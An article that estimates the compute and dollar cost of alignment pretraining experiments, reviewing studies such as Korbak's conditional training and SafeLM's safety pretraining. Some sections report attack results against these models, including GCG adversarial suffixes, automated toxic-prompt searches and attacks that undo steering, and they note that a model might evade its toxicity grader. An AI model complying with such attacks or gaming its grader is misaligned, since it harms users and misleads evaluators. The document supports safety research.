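# What alignment pretraining studies cost in compute, and cheaper ways to run them

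## How the compute cost of pretraining is measured

Alignment pretraining means changing the data or objective of a language model's first training stage to shape how the finished model behaves or what hazardous knowledge it has. Researchers might filter out texts on dangerous biology, add stories in which AI systems behave well, or tag each passage by how acceptable it is. They then test whether the resulting model differs from one trained on ordinary text. Most published studies of this kind train their models from scratch, so computer time is a large part of the expense and often determines whether a university group or an independent researcher can run the experiment.

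Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The model's parameters are a large collection of numbers that start out random. A training program feeds the model text from a large corpus of web pages, books and code, split into word pieces called tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After each batch of text, the program adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant.

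To test whether removing a topic from the corpus removes a capability from the model, a team has to train two models from scratch, one on the filtered corpus and one on the full corpus, with the same architecture, number of tokens and settings. It can't simply remove the topic from an existing model, because no identifiable set of parameters holds what the model learned from those documents. The model trained on the full corpus is the control, which the team needs to separate the filter's effect from the effects of the training recipe. Each further variant adds another run. Some designs use less compute by starting from a shared model and changing only the last stretch of pretraining (midtraining), or by training a finished base model further (continued pretraining), but neither can show what a model would be like if it had never been trained on the text in question.

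Ideally, studies would also repeat runs, since two runs on identical data differ slightly when the random starting values change, but few do. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn faster when each training document has its web address at the top. The group ran each configuration once, citing cost. To estimate the noise, they went back to a point 90% of the way through one run and compared three versions of the final 10%, each trained on different data. The average benchmark scores of the three versions had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with an effect of 1.0 point from adding web addresses. This is a sensible way to save compute, since repeating the final 10% takes about a tenth of the compute of a full repeat. But all three versions share the same first 90%, so 0.1 probably underestimates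 how much two independent runs would differ.

### From parameters and tokens to operations

Pretraining compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices of parameters by lists of numbers that represent the tokens.

When a token passes through the model's weight matrices, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product is added to a running sum. That makes 2 operations per parameter, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2P operations per token for a model with P parameters.

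The backward pass works out how to change the parameters, and it takes twice as much arithmetic because each matrix now takes part in two products. One product gives the gradient for w, meaning how much the prediction error would change if w changed; it is the error signal at the matrix's output times the number that originally came in. The other carries the error signal back to the previous layer, which means multiplying it by w. Both again need a multiplication and an addition per parameter, for 4P operations per token. Add the two passes, multiply by the number of training tokens D, and the total is

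**C = 6PD**

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used this approximation in their 2020 paper on scaling laws, and it has been the usual one since. Updating the parameters adds a few more operations per parameter, but only once per batch. This addition is negligible with batches of 4 million tokens, the size Gao and colleagues used.

Running a model on text without training it takes only the forward pass, or 2PD. Gao and colleagues had an existing 8-billion-parameter model write a short topic label for each training document, based on at most the first 1,024 tokens. The labelling took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, about as many as they used to pretrain a 1.6-billion-parameter model. A study that uses a large model to sort or rewrite its corpus can easily use as much compute to prepare the data as to train on it, and C = 6PD for the trained model doesn't include that preparation.

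The rule also leaves out part of the computation in the attention layers, where each token draws on earlier ones. There the model multiplies activations by one another, without using any parameters. For a model with L layers of width d and sequences of s tokens, this adds about 6 × L × d × s operations per token, if each token attends on average to half the sequence. The Princeton 1.6-billion-parameter model has 24 layers of width 2,048 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds 2.4 billion operations per token, a quarter of the 9.6 billion from the 6P term. The team avoided most of this by blocking attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence, and measured a 25% speed-up. The estimate looks about right, though such a close match is partly coincidence because attention doesn't run at the same speed as the rest of the model. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the extra computation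 per token would be a quarter as large.

6PD overcounts compute when P includes the input embedding table (the part of the model that turns each token into numbers), because the table is a lookup and needs no multiplication. Some teams save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass. This technique, called activation checkpointing, raises the constant above 6. In the Deep Ignorance suite of 6.9-billion-parameter models, the measured value is 8.32.

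### From operations to GPU-hours

A count of operations becomes a count of hours once the speed of the chip is known:

**GPU-hours = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)**

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if its arithmetic units were never idle. For the usual data-centre version of Nvidia's H100, that is about 989 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Nvidia also quotes a figure twice as high, but it applies only to matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern, which ordinary pretraining doesn't produce. Actual runs fall well short of the peak because the arithmetic units are idle for some of the time while data arrives from memory and chips exchange gradients. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a run achieves, counting only the 6PD operations as useful work.

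A common yardstick makes it possible to compare studies that used different hardware. The standard estimate is 6PD divided by 400 trillion operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak. At that speed one H100-hour delivers 1.44 × 10^18 operations. With parameters and tokens both in billions, the whole calculation shrinks to

**H100-hours ≈ 4.17 × P × D**

so a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens comes to 417 H100-hours. Whether 40% is realistic is a question for reported runs.

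### What reported runs show

The main Princeton model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 1.6 billion × 160 billion = 1.536 × 10^21 operations. Gao and colleagues report 1,536 H100-hours for the run, or 5.53 million seconds (the matching digits are a coincidence). Dividing the operations by the seconds gives 278 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of 28%. The standard estimate for the same run is 1,067 hours, so the real run took 44% longer. The reported figure is probably rounded, since Gao and colleagues describe the run as roughly two days on 32 chips, and 32 × 48 hours is exactly 1,536. An error of a few hours would not materially change these results.

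The other runs fit the rule fairly well. Raising the token count from 160 to 240 billion raised the hours from 1,536 to 2,304, a factor of 1.5 in both cases. The 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models reached 26% and 28% utilisation, and only the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, was clearly lower, at 21%.

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) at first appears to break the rule. The team trained 19 models, one per dataset, to find out which kinds of web text (news, opinion, instructions, song lyrics and so on) make the best pretraining data. Each model has 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Training each one took a third less arithmetic than the main Princeton run, but a reported 10,752 GPU-hours, seven times as many.

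Much of the gap is a matter of what counts as a GPU. The team, at the University of Turku, used the LUMI supercomputer, which has AMD's MI250X cards. Each card carries two separate dies, and software treats each die as a GPU of its own. The authors describe a setup of 16 nodes with four cards each, running for about 84 hours:

- 16 × 4 × 84 = 5,376 card-hours
- 5,376 × 2 = 10,752 die-hours

The second number is the one in the paper. So the "GPU" in those GPU-hours is half of an AMD card.

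Even in card-hours the run took 3.5 times as long as Princeton's. The chip accounts for part of that: an MI250X peaks at about 383 trillion operations per second, or some 191 trillion per die. The rest is utilisation. A total of 1.026 × 10^21 operations over 10,752 die-hours works out at 26.5 trillion per second for each die, or 14% of peak, half the Princeton rate. The team ran Nvidia's own training framework, Megatron-LM, on AMD hardware, which may be part of the reason. (The exact inputs matter less. Counting embeddings, the model has 1.82 billion parameters, and 50,000 training steps come to nearer 105 billion tokens. Using both would raise the operations by 12%.)

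Very small models use chips inefficiently for a different reason. The best evidence comes from *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026), which studies whether the order of the training data matters. The paper uses architectures from Pythia, a public family of models in various sizes, and reports the A100-hours for each size from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

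Those hours very likely refer to runs of 300 billion tokens, though the paper's list of costs doesn't specify the length and the study also included runs of 20 and 60 billion. The paper compares its 530, 1,140 and 2,730 hours for the 70-, 160- and 410-million-parameter models with the 510, 1,030 and 2,540 hours reported by Pythia's developers, who trained each model on about 300 billion tokens. The new figures are 4% to 11% higher. If they covered all three lengths together, 380 billion tokens, they should be about 27% higher.

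On that basis, going from 1 billion parameters down to 14 million cuts the number of operations by a factor of 71 but cuts A100-hours by only a factor of 18, from 5,700 to 320. The mismatch is most striking between 31 and 14 million parameters, where operations fall by 55% but A100-hours by only 9%. The two smallest models ran mostly on older 2080 Ti cards, which might make their A100 figures less reliable, but hours on the 2080 Ti cards also fall by only 26%, from 1,170 to 860.

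This is probably because a small model's matrices are too small to keep thousands of arithmetic units busy, so fixed overheads such as starting each operation, moving data and synchronising chips take up most of the time. The utilisation figures for the smallest models are, if anything, too high, because embeddings make up a large share of their parameters and 6PD counts multiplications for the input table that the chips don't perform.

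| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hours (reported) | Trillion operations per second per GPU (estimated here) | Utilisation (estimated here) | Standard estimate, H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 600M | 160B | 776 H100 | 206 | 21% | 400 |
| | 1.6B | 160B | 1,536 H100 | 278 | 28% | 1,067 |
| | 1.6B | 240B | 2,304 H100 | 278 | 28% | 1,600 |
| | 3B | 160B | 3,085 H100 | 259 | 26% | 2,000 |
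| | 8B | 80B | 3,905 H100 | 273 | 28% | 2,667 |
| Myntti and colleagues | 1.71B | 100B | 10,752 MI250X dies | 27 | 14% | 713 |
| Elgaar and Amiri | 14M | 300B (inferred) | 320 A100 | 22 | 7% | 18 |
| | 31M | 300B (inferred) | 350 A100 | 44 | 14% | 39 |
| | 70M | 300B (inferred) | 530 A100 | 66 | 21% | 88 |
| | 160M | 300B (inferred) | 1,140 A100 | 70 | 22% | 200 |
| | 410M | 300B (inferred) | 2,730 A100 | 75 | 24% | 513 |
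| | 1B | 300B (inferred) | 5,700 A100 | 88 | 28% | 1,250 |

None of these academic runs reaches 40%. For models of a billion parameters or more on Nvidia chips, the standard estimate is too low by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. The factor is nearly 2 at 600 million parameters and close to 6 at 14 million, after allowing for the A100's lower peak. The estimate still works for ranking studies by how much arithmetic they did, but it is optimistic as a budget for a group without specialist engineers and close to useless for budgeting very small models.

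The GPU-hours each run takes also limit which experiments a study can include. Elgaar and Amiri compared four orderings of the data at every size up to 410 million parameters, and had enough compute to run three random seeds for each ordering at the two smallest sizes. At 1 billion parameters, where each run took 5,700 A100-hours, they compared only two orderings and gave compute as the reason.

### What an H100-hour costs

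The price of an hour on an H100 depends on the provider, how long the customer commits, and whether it is the advertised price or the price actually paid. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a price index that the firm has to build by polling providers and buyers, with contract terms from on-demand to five years.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions at specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers. EconoTimes is too minor an outlet to rely on alone, but other sources give similar prices. 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, cites a rate of $3.28 on 7 September from the compute-trading platform Ornn. IntuitionLabs,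 which tracks providers' price lists on its blog, found that Lambda and Runpod both advertised $3.99 on 10 October. Amazon charges much more, at $5.97 for prepaid blocks of capacity and $6.88 on demand.

H100 rental prices fell during 2025 and have risen in 2026, which is unusual for a chip that went on sale in 2022. Lambda's rate was $2.99 in 2025 and is now $3.99, and Runpod's rose from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October 2026. Ornn's index rose 22% in the month to 7 September, which 정 attributes to a shortage of newer chips that pushed buyers back to the H100. A baseline from 2024 is harder to find. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı reports that the median on-demand price for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. That group mixes the H100 with cheaper cards such as the A100 and L40S, and the listings used to calculate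 the median change from month to month, so it is weak evidence for a modest rise over the two years and doesn't show the price of the H100 itself.

Reports from November conflict on GPU rental rates. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, online by the end of the month, describes a sudden surplus, whereas EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) has H100 rates still rising in the week to 28 November. Both could be true, since rates can rise for a week during a longer decline. Enough people worry about these swings that the exchange operator CME announced futures contracts on H100 rental prices, to begin on 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*).

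A reference price of $3 per H100-hour falls between the prices customers were paying in October and the prices providers were advertising. It could easily be wrong by a fifth in either direction, and Amazon customers would pay about double. At $3, the main Princeton run costs about $4,600, or about $9,200 with its control. Under the standard estimate, training at this price costs $12.50 per billion parameters per billion tokens.

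The $3 price is for an hour on an H100, so hours on other chips must first be converted to operations, and then to H100-hours. The Turku group used 10,752 GPU-hours on other chips for each model. The same operations would take 713 hours on H100s by the standard estimate, or about 1,030 at Princeton's utilisation, and cost between $2,100 and $3,100. Multiplying the original hours by $3 would instead give about $32,000 per model.

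## Pretraining with human feedback: models of 124 million parameters

In early 2023, developers usually pretrained a language model on whatever text they had and corrected unwanted behavior afterwards by finetuning it on chosen examples or human ratings. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it works better to use human feedback from the start of pretraining. Much of the later work on alignment pretraining builds on this study, which also takes very little compute to repeat.

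All the models have the architecture of GPT-2 small, the smallest in a series that OpenAI released in 2019, with 124 million parameters. The team trained each one from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. That is 27 tokens per parameter, roughly what the scaling laws of the time recommended for a model of this size. The study had three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

- **Toxicity.** Detoxify, a classifier that learned from human ratings of online comments, estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic.
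- **Personal information.** A program called Scrubadub looks for names, email addresses, phone numbers and the like.
- **Python style.** A checker counts violations of PEP8, the standard style guide for Python code.

"Human feedback" is a loose name for this, since no person rated the training text and the style checker only applies written rules. For each task the team trained one model in the ordinary way and five that used the scores:

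- Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest until the model has seen the full number of tokens.
- Conditional training keeps all the text but marks each sentence or line of code as good or bad.
- Unlikelihood training treats good segments normally. In bad ones, it pushes the probability p of each token down, by maximising log(1 − p) where ordinary training maximises log p.
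- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β sets how much the scores matter. Better segments therefore have more influence on the parameters.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same with R − V, where V is the model's running estimate of the score.

### How conditional training works

Conditional training did best overall. For toxicity, the procedure was as follows:

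1. Split every document into sentences and score each with Detoxify.
2. Put a special "good" token in front of each sentence whose score passes a threshold, and a "bad" token in front of the others. Leave a random 1% of sentences unmarked, so that the model also learns to handle plain text.
3. Train the model to predict the next token as usual, with the markers as part of the text.
4. To generate text, start with the "good" marker and block the model from producing either marker itself.

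The model learns what kind of text tends to follow each marker. It still learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from offensive sentences that filtering would remove. Only about the safest 5% of sentences counted as good, according to the authors' comments on *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. Most "bad" sentences were therefore harmless. Filtering used a looser threshold, keeping the best quarter of documents and going through them four times.

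The team generated 4,096 short passages from each model without a prompt and averaged Detoxify's toxicity probabilities. The average was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained one, about 13 times lower. After finetuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the ordinary model averaged 72.1 and the conditionally trained one 71.4, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated finetuning runs. The model trained with reward-weighted regression averaged 58.2. Conditional training did less well on a test of writing working Python, where filtering came closest to ordinary training.

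The team also had a larger OpenAI model search for prompts that would provoke offensive replies. Replies to the worst prompt found for the ordinary model averaged 0.96 on Detoxify's scale, against 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. Scores were still rising after ten rounds of search, so an attacker who searched for longer would probably provoke more offensive replies.

These results have two weaknesses. Detoxify both labelled the training text and graded the output, so a model could improve its score by learning to produce toxic text that the classifier misses. The paper also reports only one pretraining run per objective and task. Its error bars come from repeated finetuning and repeated attacks, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs.

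### Feedback throughout, or only at the end

To test whether feedback can be left until late in training, Korbak and colleagues took the ordinary models at 50% and 90% of training and finished them with each of the five feedback objectives. Using feedback throughout always gave better scores. For personal information, conditional training from the start produced 0.0013 detected items per character, versus 0.0018 with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. Under attack, the model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds to get as bad as the finetuned model was after one.

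The comparison with feedback used only in the last tenth of training is a little unfair to late feedback, at least for conditional training. The model had already done most of its training when the two markers were introduced, and they made both its behaviour and its abilities worse for about the first 100 million tokens, roughly a third of the 300 million available. Starting feedback halfway through leaves much more time to recover, and early feedback still does better, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the size of the gap at 10% is harder to trust. Even 10% is much more than ordinary finetuning uses, which was between 0.1% and 1.6% of the pretraining budget in the examples cited in the paper.

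### What one run costs

Korbak and colleagues don't report which chips they used or for how long. They list learning rates, batch sizes and thresholds in the appendices, and thank New York University's high-performance computing centre in the acknowledgements. The best clue is the Hugging Face page for *goofy_mirzakhani*, a model from another ordinary run by Korbak on the toxicity data. It lists batches of 16 sequences, accumulated four times to make 64, which suggests that the run fitted on one GPU.

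The arithmetic is easy to estimate:

- 6 × 124 million × 3.32 billion = 2.47 × 10^18 operations
- by the standard estimate: 1.7 H100-hours, or about $5
- at 30% utilisation of an A100: 7.3 A100-hours

Both times assume better utilisation than small models usually get, so measured runs are a better guide. At the fast end, Willison (2024) describes llm.c, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains this same architecture on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes on eight A100s. That is 12 A100-hours, which scales down to about 4 A100-hours for 3.32 billion tokens. But llm.c is unusually well optimised, and this study's code uses Hugging Face's general-purpose training program, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023).

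Unoptimised code can be much slower. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) reports times for a 125-million-parameter model on eight Nvidia A6000 cards of 3,258 seconds with optimised code and 8,778 seconds without, a factor of 2.7. If llm.c were slower by the same factor, it would take about 11 A100-hours.

The Pythia models give a similar estimate. The 160-million-parameter version does nearly the same arithmetic per token as GPT-2 small because both have 12 layers of width 768. Pythia has more parameters mainly because it uses separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. The 1,030 A100-hours reported in *Pythia* (2023) scale down to 11.4 for 3.32 billion tokens, and the run by Elgaar and Amiri scales to 12.6.

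A run therefore probably takes about 12 hours on one A100, which is 18% utilisation, with a range of 4 to 25 hours. The upper end allows for code about half as fast as Pythia's, which is quite possible because Korbak's run used a version of PyTorch that predates its fast attention routines. At the same utilisation, a run on one H100 takes 3.8 hours and costs about $11.

### What the whole study costs

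Six objectives on three tasks make 18 main runs. The finetuning comparisons add 15 runs of 1.66 billion tokens and 15 of about 0.33 billion. Their starting points required no extra training because they were checkpoints from the ordinary models' runs. The finetuning runs total about 30 billion tokens, as much as nine full runs.

The hyperparameter sweeps probably used more compute than everything else combined. Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for every pairing of task and objective, and repeated this for each candidate value of the objective's own settings, such as the threshold for a "good" sentence. They don't say how many values they tried, but they used the same fixed set throughout. The best settings for the 18 main runs include three learning rates and three batch sizes, so a full grid would have had at least nine combinations.

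If the team tried three versions of each feedback objective's own settings, there would be 16 candidates per task, including the ordinary model. Testing each candidate with nine combinations across three tasks would take 432 runs, 414 more than the 18 main ones. If the tuning runs covered only a tenth of the tokens, and each of the 48 candidates then had one full run, the extra compute would equal about 73 full runs. Finetuning from the halfway point, with a grid of nine for each of the 15 pairings, would add the equivalent of another 7 to 60 full runs.

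| Part of the study (all estimated here) | Equivalent full runs | Standard estimate, H100-hours | A100-hours at 12 per run | Cost on H100s at 18% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1.7 | 12 | $11 |
| Main runs | 18 | 31 | 216 | $205 |
| Finetuning comparisons | 9 | 15 | 108 | $100 |
| Sweeps, with short tuning runs | 80 | 137 | 960 | $910 |
| Sweeps, with full-length tuning runs | 474 | 813 | 5,690 | $5,400 |
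| Scoring the toxicity corpus once | 0.33 | 0.6 | 4 | $4 |

The total is between $1,200 and $5,700 at the reference price. The sweep estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since the number of candidate settings is a guess. Even the higher total is close to the $4,600 cost of one run of the 1.6-billion-parameter Princeton model.

Evaluation also took compute. The team finetuned 12 of the models on eight GLUE tasks, three times each. The tasks have about 950,000 training examples between them. At the maximum of six passes and 128 tokens per example, all this finetuning would use 26 billion tokens, as many as eight more full pretraining runs, though early stopping would have reduced this. The team also used OpenAI's paid service, with credits from the company, to sample from GPT-3 and to generate attack prompts with its successor.

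### The cost of scoring the corpus

Before training can start, the scorer has to read the whole corpus. Detoxify has 124 million parameters, as many as the models in the study. Scoring needs only the forward pass, so it costs about a third as much as a training run:

2 × 124 million × 3.32 billion = 8.2 × 10^17 operations, or 0.6 H100-hours by the standard estimate

This slightly overcounts the arithmetic, because about 39 million of Detoxify's parameters are in a lookup table, but padding short sentences to equal length wastes some computation. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that a small classifier took 6,000 H100-hours to score 15 trillion tokens, which gives a rough check on actual speed. At that rate, 3.32 billion tokens take 1.3 hours, again about a third of the 3.8 hours estimated for training. The other two scorers are mostly rule-based programs that can run on ordinary processors.

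Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be much smaller than the model and can run at low precision. That isn't true of one of their toxicity runs taken alone, where scoring adds a third to the compute. But they needed to score the corpus only once for all the runs on it, as they point out on LessWrong in reply to a reader who thought the method looked compute-intensive. Even the lower estimate for the sweeps implies about 36 full runs per task, which brings scoring down to around 1% of the training compute.

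Scoring the data also takes a smaller share of compute as models grow. For a scorer with S parameters and a model with P, one pass over the data takes S/(3P) of the compute of a training run. With a classifier the size of Detoxify, that is 2.6% for a 1.6-billion-parameter model and 0.6% for one of 7 billion.

The argument could fail if scoring requires larger models. A small classifier can spot an insult, but subtler judgements may need a much more capable model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to label the corpus for training a model of about 3 billion parameters. Data processing took 5–10% of their compute budget, but only because they labelled 54 billion tokens and repeated them to make 500 billion. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much compute as the pretraining.

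### From 124 million parameters to billions

The experiments used only one model size, so they can't show whether the benefit holds or grows in larger models. When a LessWrong reader asked about models with billions of parameters, the authors said they weren't sure. They saw weak grounds for optimism because toxicity kept falling as training went on. They also noted that it is harder to make larger models forget their training data, which might make early feedback more valuable.

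The experiments also didn't include the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, so they can't show whether the effect would last through it. All three tasks involve faults visible in a single sentence or line of code. Success on these tasks is only limited evidence about behaviour such as deception, where a harmful sentence can look ordinary out of context.

Other groups tried similar ideas. In the same month, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) described adding toxicity scores to pretraining text, as numbers or as instructions in plain English. Google used control markers on a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model, with good results on toxicity according to Korbak and colleagues. SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, later combined harmfulness tags with other changes to the data.

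Castillo and colleagues went furthest beyond the original two markers. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, learns from 844 labels for features of the upcoming text. The labels enter through a separate channel that the text can't alter, and users can set them to steer the model towards a concept. When an automated attacker added text to the user's request to undo the steering, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B, a stronger model steered by ordinary prompts, kept 26%.

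That comparison mixes the effect of the method with other differences, because the closest baseline at this size, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, used a different corpus and training recipe. For a strict comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter version and a control on the same data. The steered version again resisted the attacks better, scoring 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 afterward, against at most 0.83 for the control.

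A matched control for the larger model would have been expensive. By the standard estimate, 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens come to about 6,250 H100-hours, or $19,000, some 3,600 times as much as one of Korbak's runs. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because part of the model processes only the labels.)

Continued pretraining avoids much of this compute. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) applies feedback on quality, factual accuracy and safety to an existing 1.4-billion-parameter model, which then does better on generation quality and safety than an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The paper suggests that starting earlier in pretraining might bring much larger gains. Korbak's comparisons at 124 million parameters would also predict this.

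## Safety pretraining: a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test of safety feedback during pretraining, from Carnegie Mellon University. The model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters, 14 times as many as Korbak's models. It was trained on 600 billion tokens, 180 times as many as Korbak used, according to the group's page for the released model (Locus Lab, *SafeLM-1.7B*). One run therefore takes about 2,500 times as much arithmetic. The architecture, most of the training settings and the original corpus come from SmolLM2, a family of small open models from Hugging Face. The corpus consists of educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and machine-written textbooks.

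### How the team changed the data

Maini and colleagues argue that deleting unsafe text also deletes facts a model needs, including facts about wars and atrocities. They scored web documents from 0 (suitable for anyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, for instance) and treated them according to the score:

- **Score 0.** The text stays as it is.
- **Scores 1 to 3.** Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rewrites the text to keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. The prompts ask for formats such as a podcast for schoolchildren, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child.
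- **Scores 4 and 5.** A model turns the text into a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. Llama 3.1 then turns the refusals into moral lessons in the style of an educational website.

Some versions of the model are also trained on unsafe text with a special warning token inserted at about 5% of positions. This token appears only in unsafe text, unlike the labels in Korbak's conditional training, which marked nearly every sentence as good or bad.

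SafeBeam is a way of generating text that uses the warning token. The program keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token next in each. It discards the half where that token is most likely and continues with the most likely of the remaining candidates. A follow-up by much of the same group, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), used SafeBeam with ten candidates at a time, so each step took at least ten times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

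### Attack success before and after finetuning

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, as judged by another language model. Maini and colleagues measured it first on the base model, then after instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, and finally after further finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

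| Attack success rate (reported) | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After finetuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's headline fall from 38.8% to 8.4% comes from the last row, though the chart shows 8.3% there. About half of the fall depends on SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, the safety-pretrained model still complied with 23.0% of harmful requests after the mathematics finetuning.

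Finetuning on the mathematics problems undid most of what instruction tuning had achieved, even though the problems contain nothing harmful. Maini and colleagues call the increase for their safety-pretrained models marginal, but a rise from 0.7% to 23.0% is hard to describe that way. Those models did stay clearly safer than the ordinary one.

To find out which changes mattered, the team trained a series of models and tested each after the mathematics finetuning:

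- ordinary corpus: 38.8%
- only documents with a score of 0: 43.8%
- with rewritten documents added: 33.6%
- with refusals added as well: 25.1%
- with moral lessons added as well: 23.0%

Rewriting brought the largest improvement, 10.2 points compared with the safe-only model, and refusals brought another 8.5. The paper credits the moral lessons with the largest gain, but on its own chart they are worth only 2.1 points. (The text gives the final rate as 20.0%, which would make it 5.1.)

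The safe-only model complied with harmful requests more often than the ordinary one. The authors say this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but the difference is 5 points and comes from one pretraining run of each kind, so some of it could be noise. The result also concerns what a model is willing to do, whereas projects such as Deep Ignorance filter their data to limit what a model knows.

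Another comparison tested whether the warning tokens could be introduced as late as instruction tuning. An ordinary base model first trained on them at that stage had an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics finetuning, compared with about 8% for a model pretrained with them. The second model was apparently also trained on the rewritten text and refusals, so the gap probably overstates the importance of introducing the tokens early.

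The average score on nine benchmarks of general ability hardly changed: it was 42.8% for the ordinary model and 42.9% for the model trained with all the data changes. But some of these tests are too hard for models of this size, so they would not reveal a loss. The models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects where guessing gives 25%, and 19% to 21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%.

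### What one run costs

Maini and colleagues don't report which chips they used or for how long. Sam and colleagues do, for models of the same size and the same number of tokens. Each variant took 32 H100s for roughly six to seven days:

- 32 × 24 × 6 = 4,608 H100-hours, or $13,800 at the reference price
- 32 × 24 × 7 = 5,376 H100-hours, or $16,100

The standard estimate for a run is 6 × 1.7 billion × 600 billion = 6.12 × 10^21 operations, which would take 4,250 H100-hours and cost $12,750. The reported times are 8% to 26% longer, which implies a utilisation of 32% to 37%, higher than in any of the academic runs in the first section.

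Shorter sequences may be part of the reason. Locus Lab lists a sequence length of 2,048 tokens, a quarter of Princeton's, so training involves less of the attention arithmetic that 6PD doesn't count. The group used LitGPT, an open-source training library, with FlashAttention-2, a fast attention routine, so another small team could probably reach similar speeds without specialist engineers.

Applying these hours to the 2025 paper is a fairly safe inference, because the two papers share an architecture, a training library, most of their data and several authors. If the earlier work used different chips, the hours would change but the amount of computation would stay about the same.

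Finetuning and evaluation add little to the cost. According to Sam and colleagues, finetuning a model took about four H100s for four hours, which is 16 H100-hours or $48, and evaluation took less than an hour on one L40S, a cheaper card.

### When the interventions begin

Korbak's group found that feedback throughout pretraining always beat feedback added later. Sam and colleagues tested a different kind of delay. They trained models only on safe text at first, then switched to a mix with rewritten documents and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. They tried each switch point with and without warning tokens, and also trained a model on safe text throughout.

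The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, base models and instruction-tuned models were safest when the interventions began at 20% or 60%. After finetuning on mathematics, 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was safest at all three stages, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the warning token means.

The pattern was different for an automated attack called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, models whose interventions began at 20% or 60% resisted this attack much better than models whose interventions began at 0% or that had none. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

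Sam and colleagues conclude that their findings support earlier interventions. The SafeBeam results fit that conclusion, except those for GCG, but with ordinary sampling a short delay did at least as well. They also used a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text by the models' final-layer activations. It separated them better when interventions began earlier, especially with warning tokens. On harmless requests, earlier starts slightly reduced unnecessary refusals with ordinary sampling and slightly increased them with SafeBeam.

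The authors acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate the timing of the interventions from the amount of safety data. The model with interventions from the start trained on the altered mix for all 600 billion tokens, while the one whose interventions started 60% of the way through trained on it for only 240 billion. A run with interventions only in the first 40% of training would have helped separate the two effects, and would have cost another $14,000 to $16,000. Under ordinary sampling, models with later starts did better, which is more interesting because they saw less safety data.

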